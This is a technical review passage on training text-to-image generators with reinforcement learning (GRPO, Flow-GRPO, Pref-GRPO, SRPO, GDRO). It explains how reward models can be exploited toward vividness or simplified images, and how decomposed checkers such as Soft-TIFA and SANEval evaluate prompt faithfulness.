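A generator trained on a reward changes most in whatever direction raises the score most easily. Even if the reward responds correctly to attribute binding, the generator may learn little about it if another feature, such as vivid colour, raises the score more. Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), originally a method for training language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on GRPO's adaptation to generators of images, video, sound and 3D objects.

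### Reinforcing the winners of each group

GRPO draws a group of images for one prompt. The reward gives each image i a score rᵢ, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. Subtracting the mean compares each image only with others for the same prompt, so even a prompt that is hard to draw has some images with a positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt about the same influence, whether its scores differ a lot or hardly at all.

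Image generators usually start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Many current generators do this by a fixed rule, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image. Flow-GRPO, the first method to apply GRPO to such generators, adds randomness at each step so that the algorithm has different choices to compare. The reward scores only the finished image, and standard Flow-GRPO gives every step the same advantage. Liu and colleagues point out that early steps determine the overall structure and late steps refine details. When an image scores higher than the others because of its colours, training therefore also reinforces whatever layout it had.

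Suppose that the prompt is "a red cube and a blue sphere" and that every image starts from a score of 0.300. Putting the colours on the right objects adds 0.002, and vividness adds 0.020. A group of four images might then look like this:

| Image | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right colours, dull | 0.302 | −0.90 |
| Right colours, vivid | 0.322 | +1.09 |
| Swapped colours, dull | 0.300 | −1.09 |
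| Swapped colours, vivid | 0.320 | +0.90 |

The mean is 0.311 and the standard deviation is about 0.010. The update makes a picture with swapped colours more likely and a faithful one less likely, even though swapping the colours never adds to the reward.

The reward still favors correct binding. The two faithful images have an average advantage of +0.10 and the two swapped ones −0.10. When the images are grouped by vividness instead, the averages are +1.00 and −1.00, so the reward favors vividness ten times as strongly. If vividness had a ceiling, training would eventually make every image as vivid as possible. Faithful images would then score 0.322 and swapped ones 0.320, and their advantages would be +1 and −1, determined by binding alone. But a generator can usually make a picture a little more vivid, and the images may become unusable before the binding signal matters.

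### Early gains in composition

Training on a learned reward can make images more faithful. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with a related method that also reinforces high-scoring images. They chose four short prompts: a green rabbit to test colour, a cat with a dog to test composition, four wolves in a park to test counting, and a dog on the moon to test location. For each prompt, they trained a separate copy of the generator on 20,000 images.

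ImageReward's scores rose on all four. In the sample images, the trained generators added missing wolves, replaced an astronaut on the moon with a dog, and made the rabbit green instead of the background. The last change corrects attribute binding, because a word-by-word sum would score a brown rabbit on a green background as highly as a green rabbit. Some improvements carried over to new prompts of the same form, such as "A green colored cat".

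The reward was fairly reliable on errors like these. Fan and colleagues found that ImageReward matched people's judgements of generated images on 86% of pairs for colour and 74% for counting, compared with 82% and 66% for CLIP. Some of the prompts also require little grasp of sentence structure, such as the one for a cat and a dog, which requires little more than that both animals appear.

The evidence that DPOK improves on the original generator is also limited. Eight people rated the images, but they compared DPOK with another way of training on the same reward, not with the original generator. The only evidence of improvement over the original is therefore sample images and scores from ImageReward, the reward used in training. The same is true of a larger run on 183 prompts, where the average ImageReward score rose from 0.13 to 0.58.

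In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used the chat model LLaVA to describe each generated image. The reward was how much of the prompt the description covered, as measured by BERTScore, a text-similarity metric. Their prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. After training, the images matched the prompts much better. Even "a dolphin riding a bike" improved, although the original generator had never drawn it correctly, because what the generator learned from easier prompts carried over.

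Most of the images also became more like cartoons, although the prompts didn't specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing household chores may have appeared mostly as cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily.

The same kind of reward failed on counting. When prompts asked for a number of animals, the generator learned to draw writing that loosely resembled the number. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The writing affected LLaVA's estimate of how many animals there were, so the score could rise while the count stayed wrong. Hwang and colleagues later raised LLaVA-1.5's ratings by deliberately writing prompts across pictures, but in this case the generator produced the text through training alone. Black and colleagues give this as an example and do not report how often it happened.

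### Training one generator on four rewards

These early experiments used different rewards, prompts and methods, so it is hard to tell which differences mattered. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues compared several rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro, which can both interpret and create images. They trained it separately on HPS v2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and HPS v2 combined with the detector. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight scores throughout.

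Each reward mostly improved the scores most similar to it. Training on HPS v2 raised HPS v2 and an aesthetic score but clearly lowered the detector's and the judge's scores, which measure composition and agreement with the prompt. Training on the detector or the judge had the opposite effect, lowering the preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores. The mixture gave smaller but steadier gains. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS v2 run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

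VQAScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, including the two meant to measure faithfulness. This is a reason to doubt that the rising detector and judge scores reflected a general improvement in following prompts.

The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPS v2 produced vibrant backgrounds and oversaturated colours, which remained when the mixture included the detector. Training on the detector and the judge produced simple scenes centred on the named objects. Objects are easy to detect in a plain scene, and neither signal rewards anything else.

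All four settings also produced images with structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether rewards detect these faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of same-prompt images, one with artifacts and one without. A tie counts as half right in the accuracy column.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
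|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS v2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS v2 performed at about chance. The detector and the judge had similar accuracies, but mainly because they gave both images the same score in more than two thirds of the pairs. When their scores differed, they were right about three quarters of the time. A tied pair gives GRPO no training signal, so these two rewards mostly neither encourage nor discourage artifacts, while HPS v2 rewards differences that have little to do with artifacts.

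ArtifactReward, the best score in the table, is Hong and colleagues' own. It asks a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts:

score = P(No) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. An automatic procedure finds images that the model misjudges with the current question, has a language model work out why and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that do best. This needs only about 200 labelled images. The final question includes instructions to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate style. The comparison somewhat favours ArtifactReward, because its question was written for this task and the other rewards were designed for broader purposes.

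### What the trained generators could do

Adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards made images more realistic. The next table shows results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt and for realism. The two versions of Janus-Pro have about one billion and seven billion parameters.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
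|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS v2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |
| HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |

In the table, HPS v2 lowered consistency in the larger generator but raised it in the smaller one, which complicates the claim that it makes images less faithful. WISE mainly tests knowledge of the world, with prompts such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", for which the image should show mooncakes. A generator could get better at such prompts while getting worse at placing objects. On a second benchmark, where fine-tuned judges rate how well the image corresponds to the prompt, HPS v2 raised the smaller generator's score only from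 0.506 to 0.507, while the detector and the judge raised it to 0.537 and 0.542, respectively.

The realism figures also weaken the claim that the generators exploited their rewards by producing artifacts. The smaller generator's images became more realistic under every reward, so it probably made artifacts before training too. The larger generator's images became less realistic under HPS v2 or the detector alone, and slightly more realistic under the other two settings. The experiments show that these rewards fail to remove artifacts, but only some of the runs suggest that training made the artifacts worse.

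ArtifactReward penalises faults that are visible without reading the prompt, so it would penalise a deformed cube but not a well-formed cube of the wrong colour. Adding it to HPS v2 in the larger generator raised realism by 0.186 but consistency by only 0.010, which left consistency below that of the untrained version.

### Small gaps between scores

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the division by the standard deviation in GRPO's formula. Images for one prompt often look alike, and a reward such as HPS v2 gives them nearly the same score. Suppose four equally good images score 0.3200, 0.3201, 0.3202 and 0.3203 by chance. The standard deviation is about 0.0001, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The generator responds as strongly to these tiny gaps as it did to the much larger ones in the first example. Wang and colleagues call this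 an "illusory advantage".

Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. A judge model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

wᵢ = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of images in the group. The win rates then go into the same advantage formula.

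Win rates alone don't remove the illusory advantage, because the formula divides them by their standard deviation. If noise led a judge to rank the four equally good images in the order of their scores, their win rates would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages would again be −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

What win rates do change is the effect of one large difference on smaller ones. In the cube example, ranking the same four scores gives these advantages:

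| Image | Advantage from scores | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Right colours, dull | −0.90 | −0.45 |
| Right colours, vivid | +1.09 | +1.34 |
| Swapped colours, dull | −1.09 | −1.34 |
| Swapped colours, vivid | +0.90 | +0.45 |

The average push towards vividness is now twice, rather than ten times, as strong as the push towards correct binding, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. Training still favours the vivid picture with swapped colours over the dull, faithful one.

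Wang and colleagues tested these methods on FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator. When it trained on HPS v2, the reward kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated from about step 160. Training on UnifiedReward made them unnaturally dark. GenEval, which checks images with an object detector, gave these results, in per cent:

| Training reward | Overall | Counting | Position | Attribute binding |
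|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.92 | 71.56 | 18.50 | 42.25 |
| HPS v2 | 59.31 | 62.81 | 21.00 | 34.75 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 64.85 | 71.81 | 19.00 | 40.75 |
| UnifiedReward | 67.28 | 72.25 | 21.25 | 49.50 |
| Pref-GRPO | 70.53 | 74.06 | 26.00 | 57.25 |

Training on HPS v2 lowered the generator's score by 7.5 points on attribute binding and almost nine on counting. The loss in counting is better supported, because counting also fell on T2I-CompBench, another test of composition, from 61.88 to 56.34, while colour rose slightly, from 77.34 to 78.17. The results for position also differ between the two benchmarks, with two-dimensional spatial relations on T2I-CompBench falling from 28.01 to 22.06.

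After training on HPS v2, the generator's images scored higher on PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor than before. Developers who used only these learned scores to check for reward hacking would have missed the damage and concluded that the generator had improved.

UnifiedReward, like HPS v2, gives one score to the whole image. Training on it raised attribute binding by more than seven points, but also made the images darker. Training on a whole-image score can thus improve composition if the score responds to composition strongly enough, even while it distorts something else.

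### Better comparisons or a better judge?

Unlike ordinary training on UnifiedReward, Pref-GRPO uses win rates and a different judge. To separate the effects of these changes, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates and trained on those. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. The overall GenEval result rose from 67.28 to 68.13, compared with 70.53 for full Pref-GRPO.

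The conversion therefore accounts for about a quarter of the total gain on GenEval. On UniGenBench, the researchers' own 600-prompt benchmark, it accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained. Most of the improvement in composition seems to come from the judge that compares the images directly. Wang and colleagues describe the switch to relative comparisons as the key stabilising factor, which is a reasonable account of how the images look.

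Some kinds of meaning hardly improved. Pref-GRPO raised the generator's score only from 60.96 to 63.27 in UniGenBench's grammar category, which covers negation, pronouns and consistency between several things. The score for relationships between objects rose from 67.26 to 76.52. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned these scores, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of the 400 items checked, so small differences on this benchmark deserve little weight.

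Pref-GRPO also lost little when the researchers reversed a random 10% of the judge's decisions during training. Its GenEval score fell only from 70.53 to 70.12. Random errors largely cancel over many comparisons, but this test doesn't cover systematic errors. For example, a judge that consistently chose the more vivid picture would keep training the generator toward vividness.

Comparing every pair takes longer but is still practical. With eight images in a group, computing the rewards took seven seconds per training step instead of three. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of five.

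### Subtracting the score for a second prompt

Another approach is to cancel the image's general advantage before training starts to amplify it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, do this with a method called SRPO. It scores each image under two versions of the prompt T, one that starts with a wanted style and one that starts with an unwanted style, and subtracts:

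r(I) = s(I, "Realistic photo. T") − s(I, "CG Render. T")

Anything that raises the score equally under both versions of the prompt cancels out, as in the subtraction suggested earlier for Winoground. Here, though, the second prompt changes the style and not the meaning.

SRPO also passes the reward's gradient back into the generator instead of reinforcing the higher-scoring images in a group. Earlier methods of this type could train only the last few denoising steps, which settle texture and colour, because the calculation became unstable over more steps. Shen and colleagues add noise to a finished image and, because they know what noise they added, can recover the image from any step. In a test with 200 prompts, raters found more oversmoothed or oversaturated images when training covered only the last quarter of the process than when it covered the first quarter.

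Annotators rated images that FLUX.1-dev generated for 500 prompts before and after training on HPS v2.1. Most results in this area do not come from human ratings. The share of images with excellent realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%, and the share with excellent aesthetics rose from 9.8% to 40.5%.

Training with SRPO did not improve the generator's composition, and its GenEval score fell slightly, from 0.678 to 0.665. DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO trained on the same reward, lowered the score much further, to 0.585.

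A likely reason is that the full prompt appears in both terms of the formula, so most of the score's response to the cube and the sphere cancels along with its response to vividness. If text vectors were sums of word vectors, only the difference between "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" would remain. Such a reward can teach style but provides almost no signal about which object should be red.

To teach binding, the second term would need a version of the prompt with the colours swapped:

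r(I) = s(I, "a red cube and a blue sphere") − s(I, "a blue cube and a red sphere")

In the worked example, both faithful images would then get +0.002 and both swapped ones −0.002, however vivid they were. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into advantages of +1 and −1, magnifying the right signal instead of noise. This would work only if the reward responded consistently to the swap. If the difference in reward between the two prompts were mostly noise, as the Winoground results for HPS v2 and PickScore make plausible, GRPO would magnify that noise just as much.

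Shen and colleagues used the method for styles and lighting, and even there the results depended on what the reward had learned. Words common in HPS v2.1's training prompts, such as "painting", gave strong control. "Cyberpunk" was rarer, and training with it produced grid-like artifacts and little overall improvement.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

Developers can also leave the reward as it is and penalise the generator for moving away from where it started. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Write p for the distribution of images that the trained generator produces for a prompt, and p₀ for the original one. Training then maximises

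average of r(I) − β KL(p ‖ p₀), where KL(p ‖ p₀) is the average of log(p(I) / p₀(I)) over images from p

and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can compute this divergence exactly for finished images from a diffusion model, so Fan and colleagues add up the divergences at each denoising step, which can only overestimate it.

In DPOK, the generator trained on the green rabbit prompt produced more oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes without the penalty. When trained with it, the generator scored high on both ImageReward and an aesthetic measure.

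A short calculation shows what the penalty can't do. If training reached the exact maximum, the new distribution would be

p(I) ∝ p₀(I) exp(r(I) / β)

Suppose the original generator made the four kinds of image in the cube example equally often. With β = 0.01, the trained generator would get the colours right 55% of the time and make vivid pictures 88% of the time. A weaker penalty of β = 0.002 would raise the share with correct colours to 73%, but almost every picture would be vivid. A stronger penalty would keep the pictures closer to the original look but also leave the colours swapped more often. The penalty applies to all changes alike, so no value of β gives more weight to binding than to vividness.

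The penalty isn't always necessary for a high reward. Black and colleagues trained a single generator on all four of DPOK's prompts without the penalty and got higher ImageReward scores than DPOK, but the aesthetic score on "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored images. For their main experiments, they picked the last version of each generator before its images visibly deteriorated. They also cite earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggesting that a KL penalty may achieve no more than stopping early.

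GRPO has a second safeguard, called clipping. After each update, the algorithm computes how much more likely the new generator is to take a given denoising step than the old one was. If this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the step stops contributing to the update. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that clipping works poorly for image generators. When the generator's predicted next state shifts by Δμ, the average logarithm of the ratio is

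−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ² dt)

where σ² dt is the variance of the noise added at that step. This is never positive, so the ratio tends to fall below 1, and steps from winning images seldom reach the upper limit. The generator can go on reinforcing them with little restraint, and the reward keeps rising while image quality and agreement with the prompt get worse.

GRPO-Guard recentres the ratios and evens out their spread so that clipping works at every step. It also balances the influence of the steps, because those with little noise otherwise dominate training. The method is meant to prevent this decline without a heavy KL penalty, which can slow progress on both the reward and real quality. But clipping acts after GRPO has computed the advantages, so in the cube example the vivid picture with swapped colours would still start with an advantage of +0.90.

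## Checking the prompt part by part

Developers can change what the reward measures instead of limiting how far training moves the generator. DSG, for example, splits the prompt into its smallest claims and checks each one. It would score the cube picture with swapped colours 0.5, however vivid the picture was. Several groups now train generators on similar checks.

Checking a prompt part by part can supply the structure that a single score lacks, but only if the system divides the prompt correctly, judges each part correctly, and combines the results without losing the connections between parts.

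### A checker that went out of date

GenEval avoids the problem of dividing prompts because its 553 prompts follow fixed templates, which determine what the program checks. It was also fairly accurate at first. When it was released in 2023, its verdicts matched human judgement on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the raters were unanimous.

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Three people judged each image, which gave 23,226 annotations. They answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether the objects were well formed, so that they would not mark an image as unfaithful just because it was ugly. The table shows the percentage of images that each method judged correct.

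| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 points too low and ranked it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel in these totals, so GenEval must have misjudged at least 17.7% of Gemini's images. The error is much larger than the gains of two or three points that papers on new generators often report on this benchmark.

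GenEval's detector learned from COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table in a different setting, the detector labelled it a bench. It also labelled a toothbrush floating above a bus as a bird, probably because most of the objects in the sky in its training photographs were birds. So the detector also relied on a surface correlate, an object's usual surroundings. This shortcut did less harm on images from older generators, which were closer to COCO photographs.

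The benchmark has also become too easy, leaving little room to measure improvement. Many recent systems have a language model expand a short prompt into a detailed description before generating the image. When Gemini used this step, human judges rated 96.7% of its images correct.

### Most atoms right, most prompts wrong

GenEval 2, the replacement that Kamath and colleagues built, has 800 prompts, with 100 at each length from 3 to 10 atoms. An atom is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five atoms, since "a" isn't treated as one. The prompts combine 40 objects, 18 attributes, 9 relations and the numbers from two to seven, mostly at random, so they include unlikely scenes such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. The vocabulary contains no negation.

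People rated half of the benchmark's images atom by atom. Qwen-Image with expanded prompts had the best result, getting 85.3% of atoms correct but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

Much of this gap arises because a prompt is completely right only if every atom is right. A generator that got each atom right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, would get 62% of three-atom prompts and 20% of ten-atom prompts completely right. Averaged over all prompt lengths, it would get 38% completely right, close to the measured 35.8%.

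Gemini's results suggest that long prompts reduce success by more than compounding errors would. Gemini got 84.4% of atoms right with the original prompts, so the same calculation predicts 60% success at three atoms and 18% at ten. The actual figures were 58% and 4%. Some long prompts are harder because they contain more counts and relations, but this explains only part of the shortfall. For example, multiplying Gemini's separate success rates for objects, attributes, counts and relations gives about a 22% chance of correctly drawing the ten-atom prompt "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Each length has only about 50 rated images per generator, but 4% is still well below 22%.

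Atoms therefore seem harder to draw when a scene has more of them. Attribute binding is one reason, since Kamath and colleagues found that many attribute errors occurred when a prompt gave different attributes to different objects.

### Combining the answers

To score GenEval 2 automatically, Kamath and colleagues developed Soft-TIFA. The program that writes each prompt also writes one question per atom, such as "How many bicycles are in the image?" A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at the image, and Soft-TIFA records the probability pᵢ that the model gives to the correct answer. It then averages the N probabilities in one of two ways:

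arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right, and the geometric mean is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is right. Take a prompt with seven atoms:

| Probabilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Six at 0.95 and one at 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

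If the model's probabilities are accurate and its errors are independent, the product is the probability that every atom is right. For the second image the product is 0.04, so the arithmetic mean of 0.82 is a very generous score. The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean but still far above 0.04.

For images of the same prompt, the geometric mean and the product give the same ranking, because the geometric mean is a fixed root of the product. Choosing between them therefore doesn't affect best-of-N selection. The choice does matter when researchers average over many prompts and read the result as a success rate. Gemini's geometric mean score is 44.6, but people found only 31.0% of its images completely right. The arithmetic mean, 82.8, is much closer to the human figure for atoms, 84.4.

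The geometric mean also penalises a colour swap more than the arithmetic mean does. When a swap makes two of a prompt's ten atoms wrong, the arithmetic mean falls from 0.95 to 0.77 and the geometric mean falls to 0.53. But the geometric mean also magnifies the effect of the checker's own mistakes. For one image of bicycles and cows, Qwen3-VL gave the two requested counts probabilities below one in ten million. The geometric mean was only 0.01, even though the other five atoms were at 0.99. If Qwen3-VL had miscounted a faithful image and given the requested counts the same low probabilities, that image would have scored just as badly.

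Soft-TIFA agreed with people slightly better than VQAScore did when both used Qwen3-VL-8B. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures this agreement as the probability, in percent, that a completely correct image scores higher than an incorrect one. Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean reached 94.5, VQAScore 92.4 and ordinary TIFA 91.6. On images from the original short prompts, Soft-TIFA's lead over VQAScore was smaller, at 94.2 to 93.5. When GPT-4o answered the questions, VQAScore led by 91.2 to 90.6. The advantage of splitting the prompt is therefore small on this measure and depends on the model that answers the questions.

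These high figures partly reflect which prompts are hard, as do the correlations over whole prompt categories. Ranking Gemini's images by prompt length alone would give an AUROC of about 75.

Kamath and colleagues found better evidence for splitting the prompt when they ran both methods with three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore matched human judgments less well on images from generators newer than the Qwen model it used. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, perhaps because when an image looks unfamiliar, a simple question about one object is easier to answer than one about the whole prompt.

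### Using failed atoms to repair an image

A system can also use a list of failed atoms to decide what to fix, which it can't do with a single number. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) uses such a list to improve images without retraining the generator. It parses the prompt once into a fixed list of conditions, then uses detectors and other tools to mark each condition as satisfied, violated or uncertain in each image. If a colour is wrong, an editing model recolours the object. If the layout is wrong, the system usually generates a new image, because a small edit rarely fixes a layout.

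Their generator, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, scored 34.16 on GenEval 2 with one attempt per prompt. Generating 32 images and keeping the one with the highest whole-image score raised this to 41.60. EPIC reached 71.46 with an average of 13.6 generations or edits per prompt. EPIC's lead suggests that knowing which atom failed helps much more than having many images to choose from, although EPIC could also edit images and the simpler method could not.

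All three figures are Soft-TIFA geometric means, so they are not comparable with Qwen-Image's 35.8%, which came from human raters. They may also overstate EPIC's advantage, because EPIC keeps working until its own checks pass. If those checks share a weakness with Soft-TIFA's questions, EPIC will tend to stop at images that both wrongly accept.

### What gets lost in the split

In GenEval 2, the same templates produce the prompts and the questions, so Soft-TIFA doesn't have to interpret the prompts. With ordinary prompts, a language model has to split the prompt into parts, which already requires understanding the sentence. "A table with no cup on it" excludes a cup on the table but not one on the floor. If the parser reduces the condition to "no cup", a checker will reject a faithful picture that has a cup on the floor. EPIC requires that no object of a forbidden kind remain in the image,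 so it would make this mistake whenever its parser listed "cup" as forbidden.

Splitting can also lose the fact that several atoms concern the same object. "A small red cube" means that

some x is a cube, red and small

If the questions are "Is there a red cube?" and "Is there a small cube?", they test only that

some x is a cube and red, and some y is a cube and small

A picture of a large red cube and a small blue one passes both questions, because they tie each adjective to a noun but don't require both adjectives to describe the same cube. The word-by-word sum loses the same kind of information, since it doesn't tie adjectives to nouns.

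*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in which this can happen with counts and colours. A language model parses the prompt, and a detector that accepts any object name finds the objects. The system then cuts out each object and asks a vision-language model a question that doesn't give away the expected answer, such as "What color is the dress?" For "4 green chairs and 2 red chairs", the part that checks counts receives only "chair: 6". Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that the part that checks colours may also lose the distinction between the two groups of chairs.

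Under their scoring rule, if the parser lists both "green" and "red" under "chair", the system compares each chair with both colours and averages the results. A green chair gets 1 for green and about 0 for red, so it scores about 0.5, as does a red chair. A faithful picture would then get the same colour score as one with two green and four red chairs, or one with six green chairs. All three pictures would also get the same count score.

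The individual steps in SANEval are mostly accurate, but the final score agrees only weakly with people. In a manual check of 24,012 detected boxes, 96.58% were correct. Four experts rated 500 images from 1 to 5, and the score's correlation with their rounded average rating was 0.222. It fell to 0.104 when Pramanik and colleagues used the averages without rounding. GenEval's correlation was about zero either way, so SANEval is still an improvement. The manual check didn't cover objects the detector missed, which could account for some of the disagreement. The ratings were also mostly high, with an average of 3.9, and correlations tend to be lower when the images differ little in quality.

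Even a well-chosen question can get a wrong answer. In GenEval 2, people judged that four recent generators drew verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over" correctly 65.0% of the time, but Soft-TIFA's average score for the same atoms was 31.4. A generator trained on Soft-TIFA would receive a low reward for many correct pictures of one animal chasing another.

### Questions that do not reveal the prompt

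The wording of a question can suggest an answer. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) noticed in *FineGRAIN* that, for some kinds of error, judges were more likely to confirm that an image matched the prompt when they had seen the prompt. VQAScore always includes the prompt in its question. FineGRAIN usually uses questions such as "How many dogs are in this image?" instead of "Are there three dogs?", and a separate language model compares the answer with the prompt.

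Hayes and colleagues wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of failure, including wrong counts, wrong colours, negation and illegible text. Five generators produced the images, and a person marked whether each image contained the failure. On prompts where some generators succeeded and others failed, FineGRAIN matched the human label 67.4% of the time on average, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore when a score above 0.9 counted as success.

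Negation fits this approach well. For a park with "no trees, grass, children, or animals", the system generates the question "Are there trees?" and three similar ones. The vision-language model only has to identify what is in the image. The language model that compares the answers with the prompt then has to infer that each correct answer is "no".

The comparison somewhat favours FineGRAIN. Hayes and colleagues labelled each prompt with the kind of failure it was meant to provoke, and used that label to choose the question template. A system for ordinary users would have to guess what might go wrong. VQAScore also evaluates the whole prompt, while the human raters checked for only one kind of failure per prompt. VQAScore was right 84% of the time on colour attribute binding, its best category. It did worst on written text, where it matched the raters' judgements less than 30% of the time,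 so much of FineGRAIN's advantage has little to do with how sentences combine words.

### Training on a detector's verdicts

Flow-GRPO can use GenEval's checks directly as a reward. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran it on FLUX.1-dev with 50,000 training prompts and 2,212 test prompts in GenEval's format. The GenEval score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and, with longer training, to 0.89. A separate run rewarded the generator when text-reading software recognised the requested words in the image, and the text-recognition score rose from 0.58 to 0.95.

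Such gains are much larger than those from training on whole-image scores such as HPS v2, but part of them may come from images that are easier for the detector to recognise. In Kamath and colleagues' audit, the original FLUX.1-dev scored 62.9% on GenEval and 73.1% with human judges, so at least a tenth of its images were correct but rejected by the detector. A generator can get such images accepted by drawing the same objects in a more recognisable form. This could account for ten or more of the 27 points gained, without any improvement in faithfulness.

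The images changed as we would expect if this was happening. As the GenEval score rose, they lost background and detail until many were nearly flat drawings. The Janus-Pro generator trained on a detector had also moved toward plain scenes. On UnifiedReward's five-point scales, coherence fell from 3.62 to 3.51 and style from 3.24 to 3.09, while the rating for how well the images matched their prompts rose from 3.30 to 3.45. GenEval's prompts are poorly suited to detecting the damage, because a prompt such as "a photo of a red umbrella and a green cow" specifies no further detail and a bare drawing satisfies it completely.

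The damage is easier to see in images with written text, because their prompts also describe a scene. The generator trained with Flow-GRPO learned to make lettering large and straight. When prompted for a map with words on it, it turned the map into a giant banner. In another case, slanted lettering that people could read correctly scored 0.50, while the enlarged and straightened version scored 1.0.

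Twenty-one people compared images from the original generator, from two stages of Flow-GRPO training, and from GDRO, the method Wang and colleagues propose. For each prompt, the participants picked the image with the most accurate text and the image that best matched the whole prompt.

| Generator | Software's text score | Best match to the prompt (% of votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 26.7 |
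| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1 |
| Flow-GRPO, shorter training | 0.87 | 16.9 |
| Flow-GRPO, longer training | 0.95 | 9.5 |

The remaining votes were ties among the trained generators. On text accuracy, 82.6% of votes were such ties, so people could barely see the rise from 0.87 to 0.95. By then, every letter was in place but the rest of the requested scene was disappearing, and the images matched their prompts less well than the untrained generator's.

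Training with GDRO on the same reward did much less damage. GDRO uses images that the original generator produced in advance, learns from how the reward ranks them, and adds a term that keeps the best image in each group from becoming less likely. Whether a reward for one atom ruins the others therefore depends partly on the training method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GDRO does not completely prevent reward hacking.

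### Detectors for free-form prompts

*SpatialReward* extends detector checks beyond fixed templates. A fine-tuned language model first turns the prompt into a list of objects, attributes, counts and positions, together with things that should not appear. Detectors then locate the objects, and other models estimate their colour, depth and the direction they face. The reward for a count is

exp(−|detected count − requested count|)

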